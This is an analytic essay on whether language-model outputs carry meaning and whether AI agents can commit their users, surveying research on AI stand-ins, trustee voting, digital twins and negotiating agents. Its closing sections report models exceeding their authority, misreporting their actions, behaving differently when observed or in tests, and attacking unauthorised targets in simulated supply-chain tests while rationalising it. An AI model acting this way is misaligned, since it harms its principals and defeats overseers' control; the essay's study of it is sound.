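People often use names for things they know hardly anything about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example from Mandelkern and Linzen, in which Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, when in fact Gödel did. When Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, although she has no other beliefs about him. Mandelkern and Linzen infer that a speaker can refer to Peano just by picking up his name from a community that uses it, and that a language model can do the same.

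Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that Lucy refers to Peano, but they think she does so by deferring to other speakers, which requires intending to use the name as they do. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. He got the name from people who were talking about the emperor, but he doesn't use it to refer to the emperor because he doesn't intend to use it as they did. Lucy acquired a concept of Peano from the website, and that concept explains her use of his name. In their view, a model acquires no such concept.

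Cappelen and Dever's externalism doesn't require an intention. In *Making AI Intelligible*, they propose that a system can denote whatever was the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that training data mention many people called Muhammad. Either none of them is the dominant source, or a famous boxer is, in which case a system that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. The objection assumes that the system has one fixed vector for the name, but it reveals a gap in the proposal. Mara is probably not in her agent's training data, so if "my client" refers to her, that must be because of something after training, such as her messages to the agent.

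Internalists hold instead that a word gets its meaning from its role in a thinker's reasoning, regardless of what it is connected to in the world. On this view, someone means *and* by "and" if she is disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". Language models follow this pattern. But so does an AND-gate, an electronic component whose output is on only when both inputs are on. An AND-gate can be part of a circuit that has nothing to do with language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the pattern gives "and" its meaning only when the things it joins can be true or false. So the internalist has to show that a model's sentences mean something before claiming that its "and" does.

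To explain why people learn so much from the outputs if they are meaningless, Hattiangadi and Schoubye use Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a sentence. A passer-by can read the trail by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning it gets this way *ersatz meaning*. Readers do the same when a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly. They take "bat" to mean the animal because that reading is relevant to their question and likely to teach them something.

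A model's output might get real meaning from its training texts, as a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* gets its meaning from the book. Lederman and Mahowald compare models to copiers in this way. They accept that models put words in a new order, but hold that the order is sensitive to whether people could understand the result.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny this. They imagine that the people who wrote the training texts spoke a language with English grammar but very different meanings, and that the statistics of their texts were unchanged. The model would have produced the same strings, so they conclude that it isn't sensitive to whether people can understand its output. This test seems unfair, because a change in what words mean would affect the model only by changing those statistics. By the same reasoning, a thermometer wouldn't be sensitive to temperature, since it would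 give the same reading in a warmer room if the mercury stayed where it was.

### Meaning that comes with the language

Grindrod doubts that a model trained only to predict text has internal states about the world. But he thinks its outputs can still be meaningful, because anyone who uses a language relies on a system that already exists. Following the philosopher Emma Borg, he points out that people may have needed intentions to set up a convention without needing an intention each time they follow it.

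Grindrod applies two theories of language to models. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that every name belongs to a practice, in which a community shares information about whatever the name stands for. *Producers* of the practice, such as the friends of a living person, deal with the thing directly and add information. *Consumers* use the name with the information they have picked up, as everyone now does with "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language models are only consumers. However, Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice. Grindrod leaves out this requirement, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye say a model can't meet.

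Grindrod also applies Ruth Millikan's theory, which explains the meaning of a word or sentence by why people have kept reproducing it. For example, people keep making statements partly because speakers and hearers both benefit when statements produce true beliefs. An ant's trail has no such history, but Grindrod argues that a language model's output does, because training makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use each word where they did. A program that only chose the most likely word to follow the previous one would probably miss most of these factors.

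Words such as "that" are still a problem for Grindrod. Philosophers who explain what these words refer to without appealing to the speaker's intentions often rely on pointing, tone of voice or what people can see, and he accepts that a model has little access to these.

In *Babbling stochastic parrots?*, Steffen Koch argues that the names language models use refer to things because they belong to causal chains that lead back to each name's first use. Green explains in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that such theories usually require each speaker to intend to use the name as earlier speakers did. Koch considers a weaker requirement, that the speaker not intend to use it differently, which a system with no intentions would easily meet. Green finds this too weak, because if a woman who often mentioned Obama said she didn't intend to refer to anyone, people would doubt that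 she was referring to him. He also notes that Koch's argument covers names and words for kinds of things, but not words such as "all" or "must".

Green's own argument uses J. L. Austin's distinction between three kinds of act. Someone who utters a Swahili sentence with some grasp of its grammar but no idea what it means performs a *phatic* act. If she knows what the sentence means, she also performs a *locutionary* act, and if she commits herself to it, an *illocutionary* one. Her words have their usual meaning even if her act is only phatic, which is why she can say something true without understanding it. Green argues that language models are sensitive enough to grammar to perform phatic acts, so the words they produce also have their usual meaning. He takes no position on whether models can perform the other two kinds.

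Sensitivity to grammar can't fully explain why a model's outputs mean something, because a program could follow the grammar of an invented language whose words meant nothing. It also matters that the model's words come from English, which brings Green's view closer to Koch and Grindrod's than his criticism suggests.

### Three claims that can't all be true

Stone and Stojnić describe the dispute as a conflict between three claims: chatbots' outputs are meaningful, an output is meaningful only if it comes from a communicative intention, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the outputs are meaningful. Cappelen and Dever, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), defend the view that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", which knows, wants and asserts things. Stone and Stojnić object that this view does not explain what a communicative intention would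 be if ChatGPT had one. They deny that meaning requires communicative intentions.

They argue that intentions don't determine meaning even in human speech. If someone tries to say that cats belong to the cat family but says "rats" by mistake, his sentence is false rather than meaningless. If a doctor means to text his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", but sends the message to a nurse, who then tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly say that she followed his instructions. On their account, which word a speaker has used depends on the item his language system selected and on that item's history. Sita's statement about the bat is false on this account because she selected the word for the animal.

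Stone and Stojnić also explain pronouns through rules of language. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" means Phil if the poke was a response to the tickling, and Stanley if the sentence compares two things that people did to Stanley. They argue that this connection between the clauses determines who "him" refers to, whatever the speaker had in mind.

The slip about rats and the doctor's text show that meaning can differ from what a speaker intended, but not that words can have meaning without any intentions, because both men meant to speak English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept both cases and say that a model lacks even the intention to speak English. Stone and Stojnić also compare chatbots to a chess program, whose outputs are moves although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules. This is a better comparison, but the outputs may count as moves only because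 people have agreed to treat them as moves.

Stone and Stojnić want to be able to criticise a chatbot, but they don't claim that it asserts anything or means what it says. In 2025, ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading every word of her essays, although it hadn't retrieved them. Stone and Stojnić can say that this was false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to say that it would have been false if a person had written it, which is clumsier but conveys the same warning.

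### Søgaard's classification

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes *inferential* semantics, which concerns how pieces of text relate to each other, from *referential* semantics, which concerns how they relate to the world. Knowing that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle takes only inferential semantics. He finds five positions in the literature:

- Language models have neither kind. He places John Searle, and Bender and Koller, here.
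- They have only inferential semantics, as Piantadosi and Hill hold.
- They have both, because their internal structure matches the structure of the world. Søgaard has defended this himself.
- They have both, because they belong to the right causal chains. This group includes Koch, Mandelkern and Linzen, and Cappelen and Dever's earlier book.
- They all have inferential semantics, but only chatbots trained on human feedback can acquire referential semantics. He attributes this view to Patrick Butlin and to Coelho Mollo and Millière, although the latter now allow that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough.

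Søgaard suspects that people who deny that models have any semantics really mean that models have only inferential semantics. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are an exception, since they use the AND-gate to argue that a model doesn't even mean *and* by "and".

Søgaard objects to giving chatbots a special status by imagining a model that is already so good at dialogue that the final training changes nothing. The models before and after this training would be identical, but only the later one would refer to anything, which he finds absurd. Someone who thinks content depends on history could accept this result. Søgaard also worries that causal chains are too easy to join, since a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would belong to the same chains as a good one. He therefore prefers a sixth position, on which models have both kinds of semantics through a combination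 of internal structure and external causes. Internal structure might matter more for colour words, and causal chains for names.

Grindrod, Green, and Stone and Stojnić are closest to the position based on causal chains, but they don't quite fit the classification, because they claim only that a model's words have meaning, while Søgaard mostly asks what the model understands. Stone and Stojnić hold that even a simple program that stitched together passages from other people's texts would output meaningful English. So the landlord can read the agent's email as English without deciding whether the agent understood it. But he also needs to know whether Mara has committed herself to anything.

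### Speaking through a spokesperson

In March 2017, Barack Obama denied through his spokesperson, Kevin Lewis, that he had ordered surveillance of any US citizen. Although Lewis spoke the words, Obama made the assertion. Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, calls this *proxy assertion*. The principal has to authorise the spokesperson, as with other acts by proxy. The audience also has to understand what a spokesperson does and know that the principal has authorised this one.

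The authorisation matters because asserting something creates commitments. According to Ludwig, someone who asserts something lets her audience rely on it, and they can hold her accountable if she doesn't believe it or act accordingly. A spokesperson lets a person take on roughly these commitments when she isn't there.

Ludwig explains the arrangement by comparing it to chess. The rules specify how a rook moves but not which object is the rook, so the players have to treat the same object as the rook. That object has a *status function*, a function it can perform only because people accept that it has that function. A spokesperson's statements also have status functions. The spokesperson has a *status role*, which someone can fill only by acting intentionally.

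Lewis repeated a prepared statement. Ludwig notes that a spokesperson may also have permission to answer questions or explain her principal's position in her own words, which complicates the account. Suppose a reporter asks a minister's spokesperson whether a new tax applies to caravans, and she says it does. The minister has never thought about caravans, so he has no belief about this for her to express. He still seems committed to her answer until he corrects it, because he appointed her so that reporters could rely on what she says. So a principal can become committed to a statement without having considered its content.

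Mara's agent chooses its own words all the time. If it can't act intentionally, it can't be a spokesperson in Ludwig's sense. But its emails might still have a status function, since a chess rook has one without having intentions.

### "My client will take it at 900 a month"

There are three ways to explain why the agent's sentence means that Mara will rent the flat for £900 a month: English gives it that meaning, Mara authorised it, or the agent intends it.

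*English gives it that meaning.* This answer explains most of what the landlord understands. Conventions determine what "take" and "month" mean, and on Stone and Stojnić's view "it" refers to the flat because of how the reply connects with his last email. "My client" is harder to explain, because "my" refers to whoever is speaking. If Mara were using the agent as she would use a pen, "my client" would mean a client of hers, and she has none. The phrase makes sense only if the speaker acts for her, as the firm or the agent itself might. English also doesn't determine whether the sentence commits anyone, since a novelist could put the same words in a story.

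*Mara authorised it.* This explains why the sentence might commit her, and it may also explain what the sentence means, depending on what she authorised. If she had written the sentence herself and the agent had only forwarded it, her intentions would have given it meaning, as Carson's do for a photocopy of her book. If she had seen and approved the agent's draft, she would have made its words her own. This case fits well with the philosopher Quentin Ruyant's view that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which people may then adopt. Similarly, a letter in a book of sample letters comes from nobody until someone copies it out and signs it. But Mara neither wrote nor saw the email to the landlord. She only told the agent to negotiate the rent.

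*The agent intends it.* This could well be true on Cappelen and Dever's later view. The agent's intention would explain what it meant, but not why its words should commit Mara. Her brother also intended every word of the lease he signed for her without asking, and his intention did not commit her to it.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the sentence can't get its meaning from English, because using English words with their meanings requires intentions that the agent lacks. For the same reason, the agent can't have intended that meaning. Authorisation clearly still holds when Mara writes or approves the words, because her own intentions then give them their meaning.

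I think an agent's email can also commit Mara when she has given only a general permission, even if the agent means nothing by it, provided that the landlord has accepted the arrangement. Suppose Mara and the landlord agree to toss a coin, and that she will take the flat at £900 if it lands heads. If it does, she has a deal, although the coin has no intentions and doesn't say anything. They could equally agree to treat any email from her agent as an offer from her, and to read it as ordinary English. Unlike reading the ant's trail, this wouldn't be a pretence, just as people who accept a banknote aren't pretending that it is money. The email would commit Mara because she and the landlord had agreed that it would.

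### A commitment that nobody foresaw

The landlord's last email offered the flat from 1 March. Mara's present lease runs until the end of April, but she never mentioned this and the agent never asked. The landlord understands "My client will take it" to mean that she accepts his date, so he expects rent from 1 March, and Mara would have to pay for both flats for two months.

On Stone and Stojnić's approach, the reply can mean that Mara will take the flat from 1 March even though she never had that date in mind, just as the doctor told the nurse in his text to do a test he wasn't thinking of. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, there is no fact about whether "it" includes the date. But if Mara has agreed that the landlord may read the agent's emails as ordinary English, she can't reject the ordinary reading just because it costs her two months' rent. So she seems to have the same commitment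 on either view.

Mara's position is better if she never told the landlord about the agent. He then has only an email from someone who claims to have a client. On Ludwig's account, he has to know that Mara authorised the agent, and the email can't establish this, since anyone can write "my client". He took a risk by turning the other applicant away, and it is hard to see how Mara owes him anything unless she later accepts the deal.

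Suppose instead that Mara introduced the agent to the landlord as speaking for her, but privately told it not to offer more than £850. On Garcia-Godinez's account, the £900 offer was then the proxy's own, but a program can't pay compensation. The landlord couldn't have known about the limit, and Mara had invited him to rely on what the agent wrote, so it seems fairer for her or the firm to bear the loss than for him to. How they should share it depends on whether she set the limit badly or the software failed to follow it.

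The mistake about the date didn't break any limit, and a human letting agent could have made it too. Anyone who lets a representative choose the words accepts some risk of this kind. But if the landlord asks a human agent whether she meant 1 March, she can usually tell him what she had in mind. Mara's agent would answer with another email, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye would consider just as meaningless. Even if they are wrong, the second email might not describe what led to the first. It would be safer for the agent to send Mara the full terms, including the date, before it replies to the landlord. If she approves them, the offer is hers whichever account of meaning is right.

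## How well do current systems stand in for particular people?

The residents of Mara's new building are meeting at noon to agree on a position about roof repairs. Mara sleeps during the day, so she sends an AI agent. Someone could judge how well it stood in for her by comparing what it said with what she would have said, looking at how things turned out for her, or showing her what it did and asking whether she stands by it. These checks can give different results. Suppose the agent says exactly what Mara would have said, that the repairs should finish as soon as possible. The residents agree on long working days, and she loses a week's sleep. If the agent had asked for evening work instead, she would have slept well, but she might have been furious that it made her look selfish to neighbours with small children.

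### Standing in for someone in a group discussion

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define faithful representation by outcomes. In their model, a *mechanism*, such as a vote or a mediator, turns what the members of a group write or say into a decision. Each member's payoff is a number measuring how much she likes the decision. An AI system represents a member faithfully if replacing her with it leaves the expected payoffs unchanged.

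A representative can meet this standard without being a clone, which would have to say everything the person might say, with the same probability. If the mediator ignores tone and spelling, the representative can write in its own style. Jarrett and colleagues also think that comparing individual remarks can be too weak a test, because small errors may grow over several rounds of discussion. This objection doesn't apply to an exact clone, which would make no errors, but only approximate copies can be built.

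They measure how far a representative falls short by

max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | people], E[Q(ω) | stand-ins] ).

Here ω is the group's decision, τ is the mechanism and Q gives the payoffs. E is the average over everything that depends on chance, and L measures how far apart the two sets of payoffs are. A perfect stand-in scores 0. Because the formula takes the largest gap, a stand-in must do well under every mechanism and every payoff function in the chosen set.

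Jarrett and colleagues tested AI stand-ins on records of 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the UK. In each discussion, three to five people wrote their opinions on a divisive political question. A language model acting as mediator drafted a statement that they might all accept, the participants wrote critiques, and the mediator revised the draft. The AI stand-ins replaced people only for writing the critiques.

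The stand-ins were two versions of Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind model, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned both on critiques by 1,828 participants and tested them on 462 other people discussing other questions. For each person, the model received the draft, the person's opinion on the question, and their opinions and critiques from other discussions. Small models given demographic details instead of the material from other discussions were much worse at predicting what the person wrote.

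One participant supported a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The smaller fine-tuned model simply agreed with the draft on his behalf. The larger one agreed but repeated his warning, which he had probably included in the opinion it had read.

When fine-tuned stand-ins replaced either one participant or the whole group, payoffs fell little or not at all. When the stand-ins were models without this training, payoffs fell significantly. The payoffs came from another language model's predictions of how much each person would agree with a statement. No participant saw the statements that the stand-ins helped to produce, so the experiment didn't measure actual endorsement. Jarrett and colleagues accept that people's own endorsement is the most solid basis for a representative's fidelity. They say that they train stand-ins to simulate discussions, and don't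 advocate using them to replace people who are accountable for decisions.

The experiment is also much less demanding than the definition, because it used only one mediator and one payoff model. A larger language model compared the revised statements with those that the real critiques had produced. When stand-ins replaced a single participant, the choice of stand-in made little difference. The researchers think this is because the mediator ignores critiques that are far from the others. If so, a person with unusual views could have a terrible representative without affecting the result, because the mediator would have ignored her own critique too, but she might still want her views to be stated.

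Equal expected payoffs can also hide a difference in risk. Suppose the residents' meeting would certainly reach a compromise worth 5 to Mara if she attended, but would have an even chance of reaching a decision worth 10 or one worth 0 if her agent attended instead. The average is 5 either way, but someone cautious like Kate, who booked the dull restaurant, would prefer the compromise. The full definition could capture this difference by including a payoff function that penalises bad results more heavily, but a test with a single payoff function may miss it.

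### Habermolt

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of her views. At intervals she sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough to represent her. It then writes an opinion in her name, ranks statements that agents have proposed as a common position, and may propose one itself. She need not know that the discussion exists. When the paper was written, the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions.

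They first examined whether opinions that agents wrote from memory varied as much as those written after an interview on the topic. To compare two texts, they turned each into a vector and measured *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Opinions from memory had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Users can also connect agents they run themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, but opinions from these agents were just as alike, at 0.747.

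Low and colleagues suspect that the agents' opinions reflect the models' own views on a topic rather than what they have stored about the user. This would explain why having more text about their users didn't make the agents' opinions more distinctive. If anything, those opinions were slightly more like everyone else's. But only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people who take the time to be interviewed on a topic may have more distinctive views about it. The comparison also doesn't include opinions written by the users themselves, which might have been fairly similar too. So it gives some reason to doubt the agents, but it doesn't measure how often they were wrong about their users.

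The site chooses a common position with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares every pair of options by how many voters prefer each one. Low and colleagues compared this method with nine other ways of producing a statement, using ten discussions from the site. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, judged whether each statement fitted each agent's profile and opinion better than a baseline statement did. A single model had written the baseline after reading all the opinions. The two judges also rated, from 1 to 5, how easily a policymaker could act on each statement.

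| Method | Preferred to the baseline (OpenAI judge) | Preferred to the baseline (Anthropic judge) | Ease of acting on it (OpenAI judge, Anthropic judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% by definition | 50% by definition | 1.8, 1.4 |
| Habermolt's own method | 62% | 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that statements must trade representativeness for specificity, because a statement that names an actor or a deadline will lose some supporters. The OpenAI judge's scores fit this well. The Anthropic judge rated the specific statements almost as representative as Habermolt's own, so by its scores the trade-off is small. The two judges' scores differ widely on what would suit the same agents, and nobody asked users to settle the difference.

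Habermolt users can object to anything their agent has written by editing it, and the site then recalculates the result. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, but a user who never reads what their agent wrote leaves the same record as one who reads it and agrees.

A language model compares the agent's actions with its memory of the user, and the site sends her a weekly email about the action that the model rates as having the highest risk of misrepresenting her. This may miss the most important mistakes, which are those in the memory itself. If the memory wrongly says that Mara works days, an opinion in favour of noisy morning repairs will match it. Correcting the memory changes what the agent writes in future, but Mara would have to find and change the agent's earlier opinions one by one. Low and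 colleagues point out that this burden grows as an agent becomes more active. They also note that when a user edits an opinion, the site can't distinguish a correction from a change of mind.

### Voting for people's own good

Jarrett's stand-ins and Habermolt's agents are meant to say what a person would say. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (*From Delegates to Trustees*, 2025) tested what happens when a model instead votes for what would be good for that person. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted for each voter in two roles. The models acting as delegates predicted how the voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well off the voter would be after voting "yes" and after voting "no", and chose the option with the higher total.

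In one version, the total was

α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that voting for a limit on carbon emissions is worth 30 to a voter in the short term and 80 in the long term, and that voting against it is worth 60 and 40. If α, the weight on short-term benefits, is 0.7, "yes" scores 45 and "no" scores 54, so the trustee votes against the limit. If α is 0.3, "yes" scores 65 and "no" scores 46, so the trustee votes for it. In another version, the models estimated benefits for six five-year periods, and the researchers gave later periods less weight.

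Fulay and colleagues used policies on topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, and on contested topics, such as immigration and the minimum wage. They also asked each model for its own vote on every policy, without giving it information about a voter.

On topics where experts agree, trustees that gave most weight to the long term usually voted more like experts. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to almost 100%. Across these topics, agreement with experts rose by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet but only 4 for Claude Haiku. It fell for GPT-4o mini, whose votes on modified food and tariffs changed with the wording. On contested policies, the trustees' votes moved towards the models' own opinions. GPT-4o's votes matched its own opinion 63% of the time when it acted as a delegate and 83% when it acted as a trustee.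 For Claude Sonnet, the figure rose from 57% to 72%. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

Every model's own opinion already agreed with the experts on every settled topic, so a trustee that simply voted for the model's opinion would have improved there too. The results therefore don't establish that trustees are wise on settled questions and biased on open ones. To separate good judgement about a voter's interests from the model's own opinion, the researchers would have needed a settled topic on which the model disagreed with the experts.

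Agreement with experts is also a poor measure of what is good for a particular voter. Economists may be right that free trade benefits a country even if a steelworker whose plant closes is worse off for the rest of his life. To get the models' own opinions, Fulay and colleagues asked them what would benefit society as a whole. A trustee whose votes move towards those opinions may therefore be serving society instead of the voter it represents.

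A delegate serves a person's interests in something closer to the subjective sense, since a vote is some evidence of what the person cares about. A trustee aims at the objective sense, but the only evidence in this experiment of what was good for a voter was the model's own estimate. For Republican voters, agreement with the model's opinion on contested policies rose from 19% to 62%, while for Democrats it fell from 92% to 86%. Some of this could be good trusteeship, since a poor Republican might be better off with universal healthcare. But the voters were imaginary, so nobody could follow them for ten years or ask whether they approved of the votes. Someone also has to choose α, and a developer who does so decides how patient the voter ought to be.

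### Digital twins

A *digital twin*, in this research, is a model that answers questions as a particular person would. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes twins for people who earn money by filling in surveys online. A twin answered a question only if its confidence in the answer was above 75%. The twins answered 51.1% of the questions and passed the rest back to the person. On a seven-point scale, their answers were off by 0.97 points on average.

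The paper calls this highly accurate, but whether it is depends on how much people's answers vary. If they spread evenly from 1 to 7, a program that always answered 4 would be wrong by about 1.7 points on average, so the twins' error of 0.97 would be a real improvement. If people answered 3, 4 and 5 equally often, the same program would be wrong by only 0.67 on average and would beat the twins. Passing half the questions back may be the more useful result for a representative, because it saves the person some work and leaves her the questions on which the model is unsure.

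Average answers can look right even when the twins are wrong about individuals. In one part of *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people and their twins answered a questionnaire about quantitative and intuitive skills. The averages were quite similar, but the twins' answers consistently varied less than the people's. The paper suggests that the twins may drift towards the underlying model's average answer. Low and colleagues suspect something similar about opinions on Habermolt.

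Suppose four tenants rate the importance of daytime quiet at 1, 4, 4 and 7, and their digital twins rate it at 3, 4, 4 and 5. Both averages are 4, so a landlord who uses the average to decide whether to soundproof the building could ask the twins instead. But Mara, one of the tenants, answered 7 while her twin answered 5, and the twin would accept a noisy flat that she would refuse.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) treats people's own answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire as correct, and reports the twins' accuracy separately from their correlation with those answers. The distinction matters because a twin that always answered one point too high would have no correct answers but a perfect correlation. All of these scores measure how well a twin predicts answers, so they don't show whether it would make good decisions for the person or whether the person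 would want it to make any.

### Patients who can't be asked

When a patient can no longer make medical decisions, a *surrogate*, often a close relative, usually makes them. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two standards for these decisions. *Substituted judgment* means choosing what the patient would have chosen, while the *best interests* standard means choosing what is best for her overall. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that often no treatment is clearly best medically, so the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. In those cases, even a surrogate applying the best interests standard needs to know what the patient values.

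Researchers can't find out what an unconscious patient wants. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that most studies therefore question people who can still make their own decisions. Each person says what treatment they would want in an imaginary situation, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogate separately predicts the answers. One review covered 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs.

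Relatives predict patients' wishes better than chance, but not by much. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues for the claim that their accuracy rarely exceeds 68%. Accuracy also depends heavily on the situation. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surveyed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, it averaged 63% but ranged from 17% to 97% across scenarios. In a 1994 study, surrogates who had already discussed the patient's wishes with her were considerably more accurate.

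*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports what it calls the first working test of a machine-learning alternative. The researchers used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, another on information likely to be in hospital records, and a third on more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted participants' wishes more accurately than their partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

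The comparison with partners is the stronger part of this result, because the models and the partners predicted the same people's answers to the same question. Comparing 70.6% with the 68% from earlier studies is less informative, since those studies asked about other treatments in other situations. Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. If 65% of a group wanted resuscitation, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 65% of the time without any information about individuals. The two kinds of error are very different, since one leads doctors to revive someone who didn't want it and the other lets someone die who wanted to live.

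These scores measure how well a system predicts a person's answers, but a correct prediction can still lead to a bad outcome for that person. Suppose a healthy woman of sixty says in a survey that she would want resuscitation. At eighty, she is frail and her heart stops. The program correctly predicts her survey answer, the doctors revive her, and she lives for two more years without recognising her children. She may have dreaded this, or she may have changed her mind since the survey, and she can no longer say whether she stands by the decision.

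More accurate predictions of a patient's choice wouldn't help surrogates who decide by the patient's best interests instead. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a program that predicts patients' preferences. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they decided by the patient's best interests. Many of those interviewed also wanted surrogates to control how such a program is used, and some worried that it could become a way to deny expensive care.

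*Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, an earlier study, asked a language model for treatment recommendations instead of predictions. Three experts rated its advice in 50 scenarios with simulated patients, giving it an average of 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. These ratings measure experts' approval, and an expert can agree that advice fits a patient's file even if the file leaves out what she cared about most.

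### Agents that bargain and buy

When an agent bargains over a price, researchers can directly measure the deal it gets. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compared how eight models bargained for a user in seven games, with the user present and absent. On the paper's measure of payouts, the user's side gained 13.7 on average when the user was present. The gain was largest in a simple buying and selling game (35.8) and the ultimatum game (25.9). There was no clear difference in two games about dividing several kinds of goods.

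The effect also depended on the model. In a game about a service contract, the user's presence raised the payout by 37.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but lowered it by 22.9 for Claude Sonnet 5. People mostly use agents so that they don't have to be present themselves. If a firm tests its agent with users present, the results may lead them to expect too much from the agent when they are away.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) comes closer to ordinary shopping. One AI agent acts as the buyer and another as the seller, and they negotiate the price of real consumer products. According to *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), research on negotiations between such agents has found large differences in performance between models, as well as overspending and unreasonable deals. That paper itself studies shoppers who describe themselves in words without giving the agent any numerical limits, as Mara did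 when she asked for "somewhere quiet". Overspending is harder to define when the shopper hasn't set a budget.

A payout reflects how well the user fared only to the extent that it includes what she cares about. Suppose Mara's agent gets £40 a month off the rent by giving up the new bedroom window. A test that counts only the price will record a gain of £480 a year. The agent may also have correctly predicted that Mara would say "yes" if asked whether she wanted lower rent. But she sleeps worse all year, and she would have turned the deal down if she had seen all of it.

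### Staying within the mandate

An agent can produce a good outcome by doing something it had no permission to do. Suppose Mara tells her agent not to contact her employer, but a landlord wants a reference from them. An agent that obeys loses the flat, while one that writes to her employer gets the reference and secures the flat. The second agent would score higher on a test of outcomes despite breaking Mara's rule, and Mara might be pleased with it until her employer asks why she is moving. Testing whether an agent stays within its mandate would catch this, but neither test can replace the other, because an agent that did nothing would never exceed its mandate.

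On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to exceed its authority without checking back, and that in some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done. A principal needs an accurate report to find out whether her agent followed her instructions, so the two faults together are worse than either alone.

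Another improvement was that the model was less likely than its predecessor to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. For example, an agent may need to keep trying when a landlord doesn't answer an email, but it must still obey a rule against telephoning him at home.

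The UK government's AI Security Institute found related problems in GPT-6 Astra, which GPT-6.1 builds on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated tests in which the model could carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack by planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't show how often it would do this for an ordinary user, because OpenAI's standard safeguards were off and the model may have behaved differently because it detected the simulation.

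In some runs, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets that were not on the testers' list, even though they had told it that anything unlisted was out of bounds. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes acknowledged that an action was outside what was permitted, then justified going ahead because the action seemed harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. If that reasoning reflects what led to the attacks, the model had the right information about its limits and exceeded them anyway, so more accurate information about what the user wants would not have prevented this.
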